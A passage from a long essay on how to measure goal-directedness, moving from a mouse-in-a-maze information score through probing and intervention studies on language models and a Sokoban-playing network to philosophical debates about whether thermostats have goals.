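Next, we need to predict what a mouse with this goal would do. If we assumed that it would always succeed, one wrong turn would refute the hypothesis. So for each average utility that the mouse could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that achieves it. This assumes nothing about the mouse except how well it does. Suppose its average utility is 0.6, which means that it gets the cheese eight times in ten. It could do this by always succeeding on the left and succeeding six times in ten on the right. The most random policy with the same average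 instead succeeds eight times in ten on each side.

These policies all follow one formula. The probability of an action is proportional to

exp(β × the expected utility of the action),

where β measures how reliably the mouse pursues the goal. If β is 0, the mouse chooses at random. If β is ln 2, it goes toward the cheese with probability 2 / (2 + ½) = 0.8. As β grows, the probability approaches 1, and negative values describe a mouse that tends to go the wrong way.

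Finally, they look for the policy in this family that best predicts what the mouse actually does, and compare it with random guessing. The score is

M = max E[ln π(D) − ln(1/n)].

Here D is the action the mouse takes, π(D) is the probability that a policy in the family gave to that action, and n is the number of actions available. E means the average over the mouse's behaviour, and "max" means that we use the policy with the highest average. If the mouse goes toward the cheese with probability p, the best predictor is the policy that does so with the same probability, and the formula becomes

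M = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) + ln 2.

For example, suppose the mouse goes toward the cheese nine times in ten. The best policy assigns a probability of 0.9 to each of those nine choices and 0.1 to the other. The logarithms of these probabilities are −0.105 and −2.303, so the average over all ten choices is −0.325. Random guessing assigns every choice a probability of 0.5, so its average is −0.693. The score is the difference, 0.368.

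| How often the mouse goes toward the cheese | Average for the best policy | Average for random guessing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0 | −0.693 | 0.693 |
| Nine times in ten | −0.325 | −0.693 | 0.368 |
| Eight times in ten | −0.500 | −0.693 | 0.193 |
| Half the time | −0.693 | −0.693 | 0 |
| Never | 0 | −0.693 | 0.693 |

The unit is the nat, and one toss of a fair coin carries 0.693 nats of information. MacDermott and colleagues calculate the eight-in-ten case themselves and get 0.19 nats.

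The mouse in the last row always goes away from the cheese, so it is as predictable as one that always goes to it, and it probably has a goal too, such as avoiding cheese. MacDermott and colleagues mention that anyone who dislikes this mouse's score could make scores negative for systems that do worse than chance.

### What the score leaves out

The score measures evidence that the mouse is pursuing the cheese. If a mouse goes toward the cheese in nine of ten choices, that sequence is about 40 times as likely for a mouse that pursues the cheese with 90 percent reliability as for one that chooses at random. A longer series of decisions can provide more evidence, so the highest possible score is larger in a maze than in a corridor, even if the mouse wants the cheese equally in both.

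An experiment by MacDermott and colleagues shows the difference between evidence of a goal and strength of a goal. They used a simulated grid of four rows and ten columns, with a cliff along the top and a wind that sometimes pushed the agent toward it. They calculated scores for optimal policies while making the goal easier to reach. The score was 37.8 with one goal square, 21.4 with two, 16.8 with three and 18.9 with four. When a goal is easy to reach, many policies do well, so success is weaker evidence of trying. Similarly, a mouse on a floor covered with cheese would find some by almost any path, so its success would be weak evidence that it wanted cheese, even if it wanted cheese as much as before.

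The score also depends on which outcome we ask about. A mouse that always turns left, wherever the cheese is, gets the cheese half the time. It scores 0 for the goal of getting the cheese but 0.693 for the goal of being at the left end. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any policy without randomness gets the highest possible score for the goal of performing its own actions, if we allow every utility function over those actions. Shah's twitching robot raises the same problem. The measure avoids it, and so passes the first of the five tests, only if the researcher leaves the system's actions out of the proposed goal.

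Researchers also can't reliably use the score to distinguish a means from an end. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a decision affects a later outcome only through an earlier one, the system scores at least as high for the earlier outcome as for the later one. For example, if the mouse can eat the cheese only by reaching the square it is on, the mouse scores at least as high for reaching the square as for eating. Because of this theorem, researchers don't have to follow a system's effects indefinitely into the future. But a mouse with a high score for reaching the square might want to eat the cheese or just to stand there. The devaluation test could help, because spoiling the cheese would matter only to a mouse that wanted to eat it.

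### No cheese, a stone and a black hole

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective. They begin with three variations on the mouse example. In the first, there is no cheese, so every path is equally good and wandering at random looks the same as trying to find cheese. In the second, a stone replaces the mouse. The stone cannot move, so it would behave the same way whether or not reaching the cheese was its goal. In the third, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude from the first case that, unless qualified, the definition makes any agent goal-directed toward anything it cannot influence.

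MacDermott and colleagues had already proved a result that answers this charge. If nothing that a system's decisions influence affects a utility function, then its score for that utility function is 0. The reason is that every policy then earns the same average utility. The most random policy that earns it is choosing completely at random, so the family contains no other policy. The best prediction from the goal is therefore the same as a random guess, and the score is

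ln(1/n) − ln(1/n) = 0,

whatever the system does. The stone therefore scores 0, as it should, and so does a mouse in a corridor without cheese.

Rajcic and Søgaard are less sure that the result covers the black hole, because the mouse's choices still change things such as its route. But the same calculation applies whenever all policies earn equal utility, even if they lead to different states. Similarly, *a simple toy coherence theorem* notes that every policy is optimal if all final states have the same value. If the proposed goal is just to end up in the black hole, the mouse scores 0. If the goal is to get there as soon as possible, its choices affect its utility, and a mouse that runs straight in can score above 0. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the answer depends on how we describe the situation, but here the two descriptions specify different goals.

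They also object that a score of 0 does not show that the mouse has no goal. In the empty corridor, 0 is the only possible score, whether the mouse searches every corner or falls asleep. This is a good objection to reading 0 as "no goal", but MacDermott and colleagues say that a lack of evidence for goal-directedness need not mean a lack of goal-directedness.

So the result removes false attributions of goals, but it also misses some real goals. A hungry mouse searching an empty corridor is in the same position as the knight looking for the Grail. We could test the mouse in many corridors, only some of which contain cheese. If it reliably finds the cheese when there is some, it is probably looking for cheese when there is none. We couldn't run the same test on the knight without a Grail for him to find.

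A mouse may also choose badly for reasons unrelated to its goal. If it finds the cheese nine times in ten, it may care about the cheese less than a mouse that never misses, or it may have a blocked nose. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a method from Everitt and colleagues that could distinguish these explanations. The researchers measure what a system can do, work out the best it could achieve with those abilities, and compare that with what it does achieve. A mouse with a blocked nose could then count as fully committed to the cheese despite its wrong turns.

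### How finely to describe a goal

Rajcic and Søgaard raise a harder objection, which the result about influence does not address. The mouse may want this particular piece of cheese or any piece. It may want to eat now, to claim the cheese and eat it later, or only to stop being hungry. They state the problem more generally as distinguishing a system that aims at a certain set of conditions from one that aims at the same set plus one more. For example, a tennis player may be trying to win, or to win in under an hour.

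If the experimenter uses only cheddar, "getting cheese" and "getting cheddar" are the same outcome in every trial, so the mouse gets the same score for both. The experimenter can separate them by putting cheddar at one end and brie at the other. A mouse that always goes to the cheddar scores 0.693 for getting cheddar and 0 for getting cheese, because it would have got cheese either way. But the experimenter would still have to ask whether the mouse wants mature cheddar, and no series of tests rules out every finer description.

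Sometimes the behaviour itself favours one description. In the cliff experiment, MacDermott and colleagues also searched for the utility function that best predicted each policy. The scores for these functions stayed between 32 and 36 as the goal region grew, because the policies kept heading for the nearest goal squares. The goal "reach the nearest squares" predicted the policies better than "reach the goal region", although the researchers had rewarded the second.

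Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a goal-directedness score indicates only how well a formal model fits a system. That seems correct, but the fit can still be objective. The distance between two villages depends on whether we measure it along the road or in a straight line, but neither distance is a matter of opinion. Similarly, two researchers who choose the same outcome and causal model will calculate the same score for the mouse, though they can't use the score to decide which outcome to choose.

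The mouse may also still have a definite goal. A woman running for the 8:15 train is trying to catch a train, to catch that train and to get to work, and all three descriptions are true. The mouse's goal may just be less specific than our words, so that nothing about the mouse settles whether mature cheddar would satisfy it better than mild.

Rajcic and Søgaard also add a second mouse. If each mouse's choice depends on the other's, the arrows in the causal diagram form a loop, which this kind of model does not allow. Other methods can handle such loops, but the calculations quickly become too large. This limits where we can use the measure, but it is no reason to doubt that mice have goals, since a mouse presumably still wants cheese when another mouse is present.

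### A planner and a lookup table

Imagine two robot mice. One is a planner with a map of the corridor and a description of what it is supposed to reach. It works out where each step would take it and chooses the one that ends at the cheese. The other has only a two-row lookup table, which lists an action for each situation. It goes left if the smell comes from the left and right if the smell comes from the right. Both robots always reach the cheese and score 0.693, because the score depends only on what a system does in each situation.

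A follower of Dennett can say that the robots have the same goal, because supposing that they want the cheese predicts both equally well. A defender of the shortest-program test might disagree, because the table robot's two rows are shorter than any model of a corridor. Someone who thinks a goal requires a representation of the goal state has to say that only the planner has a goal. The table robot's sensors may represent where the cheese is, but nothing in it represents *getting* the cheese. On this view, a high score can be good evidence that a system has a goal, but having a goal never consists in getting a high score.

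Our definition of action selection supports her on one point, since it requires a system to produce an action *because* the action leads toward the goal state. The planner goes left because left leads to the cheese, while the table robot goes left because that is the action listed in the row, and it would do the same if the row were a misprint. So a system can make all the right choices without selecting its actions in this sense, and we can't tell whether it selects them this way by watching its choices in the corridor.

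Whoever wrote the table robot's rows selected its actions by working out which way the cheese would be. A defender of the robot could argue that it therefore does go left because left leads to the cheese. That explains why the table is a good one, but the explanation depends on the author, who is not part of the robot. Natural selection similarly explains the aim of a frog's strike without being part of the frog.

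The philosopher Ned Block made a similar point about intelligence with a much larger table. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, he imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every point in every possible conversation of a certain length. He argued that two systems could be alike in everything they do and would do, yet differ in whether their behaviour is intelligent, because they process information differently. Hanoch Ben-Yami replied in *Behaviorism and psychologism* that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. Even if Ben-Yami is right about conversation, the same kind of reply doesn't work for the two robots in the corridor, because their behaviour is identical and has no flaw.

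The table robot may still have a goal in the wider sense that biologists use. *E. coli* also follows a fixed rule without calculating where it will end up, so if that is enough to deny the robot a goal, the bacterium has none either. Anyone who accepts Trestman's implicit goals could attribute one to both. But the psychologists' narrower sense requires the behaviour to depend on a representation of the outcome, and the table robot clearly fails that requirement.

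### Changing the surroundings

The two robots behave differently when something happens that the table does not cover. Suppose the floor now moves, carrying each robot to the right when it steps left and to the left when it steps right. Once the planner has learned how the floor works, it steps away from the cheese to reach it. The table robot has no row for moving floors, so it keeps stepping toward the cheese and is carried away from it. Its score is still 0.693, because it now misses the cheese every time. Only the version of the measure that gives negative scores for doing worse than chance would show the difference.

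A system that fails this way may still have a goal, as Hershberger's chicks and their retreating food bowl suggest. A planner that did not yet understand how the floor moves would also fail. Success on the moving floor is more informative because neither of the table's two rows could produce it, though a longer table could.

MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure covers only the situations a system gets into. Imagine two mice that would behave identically in every room of a house but turn different ways at the front door. One enters a room where both mice would run straight to the cheese, and the other enters a room where both would wander about, so their scores may be very different. MacDermott and colleagues suggest changing the surroundings, because a system's true goal should still predict its behaviour after the change, while a goal that merely happened to fit should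 not. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) also proposes interventions, to distinguish the mere appearance of a goal from a mechanism that stores information about one.

A long enough lookup table could contain the right answer for every change an experimenter tries. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* explains how a program's size can still show that it isn't just a table. A table needs an entry for every situation it handles, whereas a program that works out the answer stays the same length. If a corridor has 20 features that can each be present or absent, there are 2²⁰ (1,048,576) possible corridors, and each further feature doubles the number. Even the most compressed table grows as it covers more cases. So if we know the size of a robot's program, and the robot handles more situations than a table of that size could hold, then it is not simply using a table.

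That would not establish that the robot plans. A rule such as "tumble less when conditions improve" is short and works in countless surroundings, but it doesn't represent a destination. We also had to know the size of the program, which is a fact about the robot's insides, just to rule out the table. MacDermott and colleagues think that if researchers could work out the algorithm a neural network has learned, they might identify which outcomes it is directed at in a way that would still hold when its surroundings changed.

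## Two trained neural networks: looking for the goal inside

A mouse may miss the cheese because it cannot smell it or because it wrongly believes the cheese is on the left. Anyone who scores only the mouse's choices can therefore mistake inability or a false belief for the lack of a goal.

Neural networks make it easier to tell these cases apart. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, which training adjusts until the program does well at a task. Because nobody writes its rules, researchers don't know in advance whether it contains anything like a goal. But they can record all of its internal activity, change any part of it and run the network again, which they cannot do with a mouse.

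### Judging a model by what it can do

Researchers can allow for inability without looking inside. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's resources and abilities to achieve a given goal. Their score is

GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result).

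Everitt and colleagues tested eight language models, programs that produce text one small piece at a time. In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two of several blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but every measurement contained a random error. To measure a model's ability, they also asked it just to estimate the height of a single block. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always used the two blocks it estimated to be tallest.

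Suppose two random blocks make a tower of 15 centimetres on average, the simulated builder averages 17, and the model averages 16. The model's score is (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5. For a model that is worse at measuring, the simulated builder might average only 16. If that model also averages 16, it scores 1, although its towers are no taller than the first model's.

Most of the models, which date from early 2025 or before, did not fully use their abilities. Every one of them measured a block fewer times when measuring was a step toward building a tower than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably measure them again, then went on to build without doing so. No model was perfect at a task in which random errors sometimes replaced its moves, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash still scored very high on goal-directedness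 because they did about as well as their abilities allowed.

The length of the conversation does not fully explain the low scores. When Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the same steps, one at a time, in a single long conversation, the models generally did better than when they had to organise the task themselves.

A low score is evidence only about the goal the model was given. Everitt and colleagues point out that training may also have taught models to keep their output short, so a model that measures each block once may be pursuing brevity. Similarly, someone who rushes a crossword because her train is about to arrive has another goal. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

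### A language model in a grid of text

To look for false beliefs, researchers have to know what information a system has. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied GPT-OSS-20B, a small language model from OpenAI that anyone can download. The model received a grid of text characters, with A for its own position, G for the goal and # for walls. It had to reach the goal in as few steps as possible, reasoning in writing before it moved one square up, down, left or right.

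Arghal and colleagues first tested the model's behaviour. They reflected and rotated the grids, and swapped the start with the goal, so that each puzzle looked different but was equally hard. A model that just tended to move right would have done worse on some versions than on others. They found no significant difference across 300 pairs of grids, so a strong habit of that kind is unlikely, though a slight one is possible.

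They also put a key in some grids. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always collected the key, opened the door and reached the goal. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model collected it in only 17 percent of runs. This resembles the devaluation test, and the model mostly passed. But its task was easier than the rats' because it could see that there was no door and did not have to combine two things it had learned separately.

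The useless key still had some influence. About 3 percent of the model's moves did not follow a shortest path, and 75 percent of those headed toward the key. By comparison, roughly half of all random moves on an open floor would bring the model closer to any given square. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress, as in games. Their instructions may also have contributed, since they stressed that the model must pick up the key before it could open a door.

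In another test, two equally short routes led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them. The model collected the key in 67 percent of runs. This shows a preference, but it is weak evidence that the model had a second goal, because collecting the key did not make the route longer.

### A map inside the model

Arghal and colleagues then trained probes, small classifiers that extract information from a network's internal activity. They recorded the activity at the last few markers of the prompt, just before the model began to reason. These markers are the same for every grid, so any information about the grid found there must have come from earlier in the text. The probe received this activity and the coordinates of a square, and was trained to classify the square as the model's position, the goal, a wall or open floor.

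A nonlinear probe, which can respond to combinations of signals, classified about 70 to 76 percent of squares correctly. A linear probe, which can only add up weighted signals, classified 39 percent correctly on the grids where the nonlinear probe did best. The decoded map often marked several neighbouring squares as the goal, but its best guess was on average less than two squares from the real goal, even in the largest grids.

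Next, Arghal and colleagues compared the model's moves with the shortest routes on each decoded map. On average, 82.5 percent of its moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong in the true grid, 57.9 percent were optimal on the decoded map. For example, if the goal is to the left but the map places it straight above, moving up is a mistake in the grid but sensible according to the map. They conclude that many failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

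I think the 57.9 percent is weaker evidence than it looks. When the goal is up and to the left on an open floor, two of the four moves are optimal, so many of the model's errors would count as optimal moves even on a map unrelated to its beliefs. The figure was 88 percent in grids with few walls, where several moves are often optimal, and 37 percent in mazes, where usually only one is.

About 87 percent of the model's moves fitted the true grid, slightly more than fitted the decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map, 61 to 87 percent were right in the true grid, depending on its size. In many of those cases the model probably had better information than the probe recovered. So some of the model's errors may well have come from false beliefs, but the decoded map is only a rough guide to which errors did.

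Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves at once. It predicted the first move correctly 42 percent of the time before the model reasoned and 66 percent afterwards. Before reasoning, it predicted all of the first five moves correctly 7 percent of the time, compared with about 0.1 percent for random guessing. But routes often run straight for several squares, so guessing the same move five times would also beat random guessing. The result suggests that the model encoded some information about its route in advance, but not that it had worked out a detailed plan.

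### Why decoding is not enough

A successful probe shows that a network contains some information, but not that the network uses it. A forester can likewise read a tree's age from its rings, though the tree does not use them to keep track of its age. To count as a representation, the information must guide behaviour because of what it stands for. Information about the future is especially hard to interpret. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) notes that such information may reflect anticipation, or may just be useful for the model's current prediction.

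To find out whether a network uses some information, researchers have to change that information and see whether the network's behaviour changes to match. They can add a pattern of activity, or replace the activity in one run with activity from another. They can also remove the information, which *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) describes as a test of whether it is necessary. They need to compare each of these changes with irrelevant ones, because almost any damage to a network may alter what it does.

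Arghal and colleagues took pairs of grids that required different moves and differed in the position of the goal or of the model, then replaced the network's activity on one grid with its activity on the other. Copying a single layer, one of the network's successive stages of processing, never changed the move in 456 attempts. Copying all the layers at once did change it, but only at the text of the grid or just before the answer. Since replacing everything the network has computed about a grid is much like giving it a different grid, this result is weak evidence that the decoded map guided the moves.

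The failures also don't prove that the model made no use of the map. The network may hold information about the grid in several layers, so that the unchanged layers make up for the altered one. Similarly, a shopper who has the same list on her phone and on paper may buy the same things even if the paper list is changed.

### Sokoban: changing a plan

Researchers had more success with a network trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player cannot pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained the network by reward alone for 250 million moves. They did not give it an explicit model of how its moves would affect the board, or a procedure for planning.

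Linear probes could decode two facts about each square from the network's internal activity: the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Either could also be "never". The activity is laid out like the board, and the probes needed only the 32 numbers at the square's position. Probes given only the board did far worse, so the network had already computed most of what was needed to predict its own future moves.

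When Bush and colleagues drew the answers as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Some routes grew forward from a box and others backward from a target. In some puzzles, the network began with an obvious route that would not work, then replaced it with a longer one. When they made the network wait five steps before moving, the decoded plans became more accurate.

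Then they changed the plans. For a class of answer *k*, such as "never", a probe has learned a pattern of 32 numbers, *w*ₖ. They added this pattern to the activity *g* at a chosen square:

new *g* = *g* + *w*ₖ.

The researchers built puzzles with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long route. They added the pattern for "never" along the short route and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An attempt counted as a success only if the network then solved the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, they added random patterns of similar strength.

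| Layer changed | Player walks the long way: probe's pattern | Random pattern | Player pushes a box the long way: probe's pattern | Random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random patterns worked surprisingly often, and their results varied widely, perhaps because disrupting the short route is sometimes enough to send the player the other way. But the probes' patterns worked much more often in every layer. This is good evidence that the decoded arrows guide the network's behavior, and that it selects actions partly because of where they lead. In that respect it is more like the robot mouse with a map than the one with a lookup table.

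The network's arrows describe its route to the goal. The experiment made that route worse, but the network still put every box on a target. Since the arrows usually end at targets, they roughly specify how the solved board will look, which is closer to a representation of a goal state than anything researchers have found in a bacterium or a flatworm. To test whether the network represents the goal separately from the route, an experimenter could try to make it treat an ordinary square as a target and see whether it pushes a box there.

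### A correct belief and a wrong move

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) returned to GPT-OSS-20B in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, using a single grid with a key and a door. They found a kind of failure that can't be explained by an inability to see the grid or by a false belief. In three examples, the model chose to go one way even though it correctly reported that a wall blocked that way.

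Okcu and colleagues measured such failures by comparing the model's move with the best move given its decoded beliefs. Suppose a probe gives an 80 percent chance that the model represents its position as square X and a 20 percent chance that it represents it as square Y. Moving left is worth 10 at X and nothing at Y, so its expected value is 8. Moving up is worth 4 at either square, so a model that moves up loses 8 − 4 = 4 in expected value. They call this loss the belief–action gap.

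On Okcu and colleagues' scale, the average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it, although the model's location became harder to decode. Reasoning therefore seems to have improved how the model used information more than the information itself. This conclusion depends on estimates of how much the model valued each square, which the researchers inferred from its moves. After reasoning, those estimates predicted only 45 percent of moves from new positions, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

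Changing the model's written reasoning often changed its move. Okcu and colleagues interrupted the reasoning partway through, inserted a sentence stating that the model's second-choice move was correct, and made the model choose. When the model had given its eventual move a probability below 70 percent, it always switched to the suggested one. Even when that probability was 95 percent or more, it switched in 62.5 percent of cases. A neutral sentence changed the choice in only 9.6 percent of cases.

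Changing the model's internal activity had much less effect. Adding a pattern associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6 percent of cases, no more often than adding a random pattern did. The researchers made these changes at a place in the network where a probe could measure how decided the model was, but the model may select its move elsewhere. They conclude only that these particular changes did not control the move.

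The reasoning text therefore helps guide this model, so researchers who looked only at its internal activity at one moment would miss part of the process. But an inserted sentence that changes the model's course does not necessarily change its goal. The model may still be aiming for the same square but following wrong directions from the inserted sentence.

### Larger and newer models

GPT-OSS-20B is a small model, and larger ones may work differently. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) studied Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. It counts a model as planning only if an internal representation of a later word both causes that word and shapes the words before it. For example, a model that plans to write "accountant" must first write "an", not "a". The ability grew with model size, but even the larger models seldom planned far ahead when completing rhyming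 couplets.

*Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes between having information that would be useful for a plan and having a particular place in the network where the plan forms. It concludes that such places depend on a model's design as well as its size, and do not always appear when the information is strong. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) reports that models represent their future behaviour separately, and that these representations are better targets for intervention. So the failure to control GPT-OSS-20B by changing one layer may be due to where researchers looked as well as which model they chose.

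More capable models can also have correct information and use it badly. *STOCKTAKE* (2026) tested the most advanced models of the time on a simulated task involving decisions about suppliers, and compared them with a program that received the same observations. The models failed mostly at deciding what to do, not at estimating the state of the simulated world. The comparison slightly favoured the program, which knew the exact probabilities of changes in that world, while the models had only a verbal description.

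A stronger model may therefore fail for a different reason than a weaker one, and the balance between false beliefs and poor decisions can change with the task. When Arghal and colleagues hid parts of the grid, even GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model from 2025, retraced its steps unnecessarily and headed for known dead ends. It may have lacked practice at such puzzles, and later models may not have this weakness.

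### A probe for goal-directedness itself

The probes so far looked for maps and plans. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, had earlier tried to detect goal-directedness directly, whatever the goal. They imagined producing policies in two ways, by picking them at random, or by picking a random reward and finding a policy that does nearly as well as possible at earning it. The goal-directedness of a policy is then

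G = (probability of getting it by optimising a reward) / (probability of getting it at random).

If both methods supply the same number of policies, a classifier can estimate this ratio. When it gives an 80 percent chance that a policy came from optimising a reward, G is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. In small artificial worlds, the most useful clue was whether a policy made the agent stay in place, which random policies did more often.

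Xu and Rivera also compared policies trained on sparse rewards, which come in only a few situations, with policies trained on more frequent ones. They reasoned that an agent needs to look further ahead when rewards are rare. They applied this idea to a language model by training copies of Llama-2-7B on worked mathematics problems. Some copies learned from every piece of text in a solution and others from only one. A classifier given the copies' internal activity could tell the two kinds apart, even when the copies had trained on a different set of problems.

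This shows that the kind of training has a recognisable effect on a network, but that effect need not be a goal. An agent rewarded only at the exit of a maze has to look ahead to find the exit, but a model that learns from one word of a solution does not obviously need to look further ahead than one that learns from every word.

Rajcic and Søgaard criticise such probes, arguing that the same goal can take many different forms in different systems, so a probe that recognises it in one may miss it in another. To illustrate this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and trained a classifier to tell from a network's numbers which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This result is a good reason not to expect one probe to work for every network. But it is not much evidence against the Sokoban study, whose probes read a single network's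 activity while it played. It is also doubtful whether networks that only sort points into two groups have goals at all.

### Goals that lie partly outside

Rajcic and Søgaard raise the deeper objection that the inside of a system may not fully determine its goal. They imagine a mouse that has learned to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. They also describe an astronaut who thinks she is travelling to the Evening Star and does not know that it is Venus. They argue that examining the inside of either one could not reveal its whole goal, because the environment partly defines that goal.

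The mouse is the less convincing example. If it ran just as readily to a yellow sponge and stopped searching when it got there, we would have good reason to think its goal was something yellow. Cheese would explain how the mouse came to search for yellow things, much as food explains why a bacterium swims toward MeAsp, but cheese need not be the mouse's goal.

The example of the astronaut is harder to dismiss. She is heading for Venus even though she would deny it. If a different planet had shone in the same part of the sky, an astronaut with an identical brain would have been heading for that planet instead, so what her thought is about depends on her environment. But the environment alone does not determine her goal either, since a colleague under the same sky may be heading for Mars, and the difference between them is inside their heads.

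Rajcic and Søgaard also cite an experiment by El-Gaby and colleagues, who found cells in mouse brains that track how far the animal has progressed through a task. On their reading, the mice need not represent the goal explicitly to reach it. If so, probing only for an explicit representation of the goal might find nothing, even in an animal that is clearly progressing towards it.

This objection is a problem for any attempt to identify a goal from a network's activity alone, which was not the aim of the Sokoban study. Bush and colleagues could interpret a pattern as "push this box left" only because they had matched the network's activity with what later happened on the board. Without that comparison, they would have had 32 numbers at each position and no way of knowing that any of them concerned a box.

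## A thermostat: whether all four features together are enough

We can understand how a thermostat works without a probe. In one common design, a strip of two metals bends as the air cools until it touches an electrical contact and switches the heater on. As the room warms, the strip bends back and the heater goes off. Turning the dial moves the contact, so the strip touches it at a different temperature.

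Suppose the dial is at 20 degrees and somebody opens a window for ten minutes. The thermostat and its heater together show all four features in a minimal form:

- The position of the contact represents 20 degrees.
- The system persists, because the room returns to about 20 degrees once the window is shut.
- It selects between two actions, heating and not heating, and produces whichever brings the room closer to 20 degrees.
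- It is sensitive to error, because the gap between the strip and the contact depends on how far the room is from 20 degrees.

If the four features are jointly sufficient, the thermostat and heater have the goal of keeping the room at 20 degrees. Anyone who rejects this must require a stronger version of one feature or add a fifth.

Action selection is the easiest requirement to strengthen. If an electrician wires the thermostat to an air conditioner by mistake, it will cool the room whenever the room is too cold. So it doesn't switch the heater on *because* heating leads to 20 degrees. Like the robot mouse with a lookup table, it produces whatever its wiring pairs with each situation, so on a strict reading of the definition it doesn't select actions. But that reading also excludes *E. coli*, since a cell with reversed receptors would swim away from food by the same rule.

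### McCarthy's three beliefs

One response is to accept that the thermostat has a goal. McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, ascribed both a goal and beliefs to a thermostat that turns the heat off one degree above its setting, turns it on one degree below, and otherwise leaves it alone. The goal is that the room should be OK, and there are three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK). He ascribed to it no beliefs about whether the heat is on or about its own beliefs.

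Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints a passage in which the philosopher John Searle calls this his favourite exaggerated claim on behalf of computers. McCarthy, however, qualified the claim. He thought it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine when doing so expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps people to understand, predict or repair the machine. He admitted that it is hardly useful for one simple thermostat, and that he was partly trying to provoke. It is more useful for thermostats as a class, which measure temperature in many ways but would all have the same three beliefs. He also did not think that complexity was what mattered. In a note in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, he points out that cars are more complex than thermostats, yet it is hard to ascribe beliefs or goals to them.

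McCarthy's example of his own house is a better argument than his definitions. When it became too hot upstairs, he considered whether one of the thermostats had a false belief about the temperature. In fact, a stuck valve had prevented a controller from shutting off the hot water, so the house had settled at a temperature different from its set point. A heating system can therefore miss its goal, which Bedau's marble never could, so someone can accept that the system has a goal without accepting that marbles do.

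The same story shows that knowing a thermostat's goal helps us predict little of what it will do. If a woman wants her bedroom cooler and the valve sticks, we expect her to try something else. McCarthy's household turned everything off, let the house cool and then warmed both floors together. He remarks that the heating system was physically able to do this but lacked "the knowledge or the will". By his own test, then, "it wants the room at 20 degrees" probably doesn't express the same information about a thermostat as it does about a person.

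### Bennett's unity condition

In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, Bennett argues that a thermostat has no real thoughts or wants, because a single mechanism accounts for everything it does. In his example, the switch closes when the temperature falls to 66 degrees Fahrenheit and opens when it rises to 70. This explanation doesn't need to mention 68 degrees, the temperature the thermostat supposedly aims for.

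An animal looking for food may run, dig, climb or keep still, in response to many kinds of sights, smells and sounds. Bennett thinks probably no single mechanism covers exactly these cases. In each case the animal does what it thinks will get it food, so explaining its behavior by its goal captures a pattern that explanations by mechanism would miss. He calls the requirement that a goal explanation capture such a pattern the unity condition, and he accepts that systems can meet it to different degrees.

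The philosopher Donald Davidson took Bennett to imply that an animal could lose its goals when somebody discovered how it worked, and Bennett had to correct him. The condition depends on whether a single mechanism exists, not on whether anyone knows about it. It therefore avoids the odd consequence of Nagel's account, on which discovering a law of nature could make a system lose its goal.

Christopher Peacocke objected that a creature might have only one way of catching flies and still be trying to catch them. Bennett replies that such a creature would still meet the unity condition if it responded to many different sensory clues. If it makes one kind of movement in response to one kind of stimulus, he sees no strong intuitive reason to credit it with thoughts and wants. He supports the condition with a chameleon. If we learned that one simple mechanism linked the fly's position to the movement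 of the chameleon's tongue, he thinks, we would say "Oh, so that's all it was!" and stop supposing that the chameleon had thoughts about the fly. He may be right about the thoughts, but people who learn that a frog's strike is fast, fixed and impossible to correct still say that the frog was trying to catch a fly. Bennett's condition is more plausible as a requirement for wanting something than for having a goal.

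It is also unclear why variety should matter so much. A box of ten thermostats, each with a different kind of sensor and heater, would come closer to meeting the condition than any one of them alone. If none of the ten has a goal, it is hard to see how putting them in a box could create one, unless it also matters how they are connected.

### Dretske on misrepresentation

The philosopher Fred Dretske wanted to know how the *content* of a belief could explain behaviour. Lockery and Stich illustrate the problem with the example of a man who walks into his kitchen because he wants a drink and thinks there is one there. He also walks because nerve impulses make his muscles contract, and if those impulses are enough to move him, the content of his belief seems unnecessary to explain why he walks.

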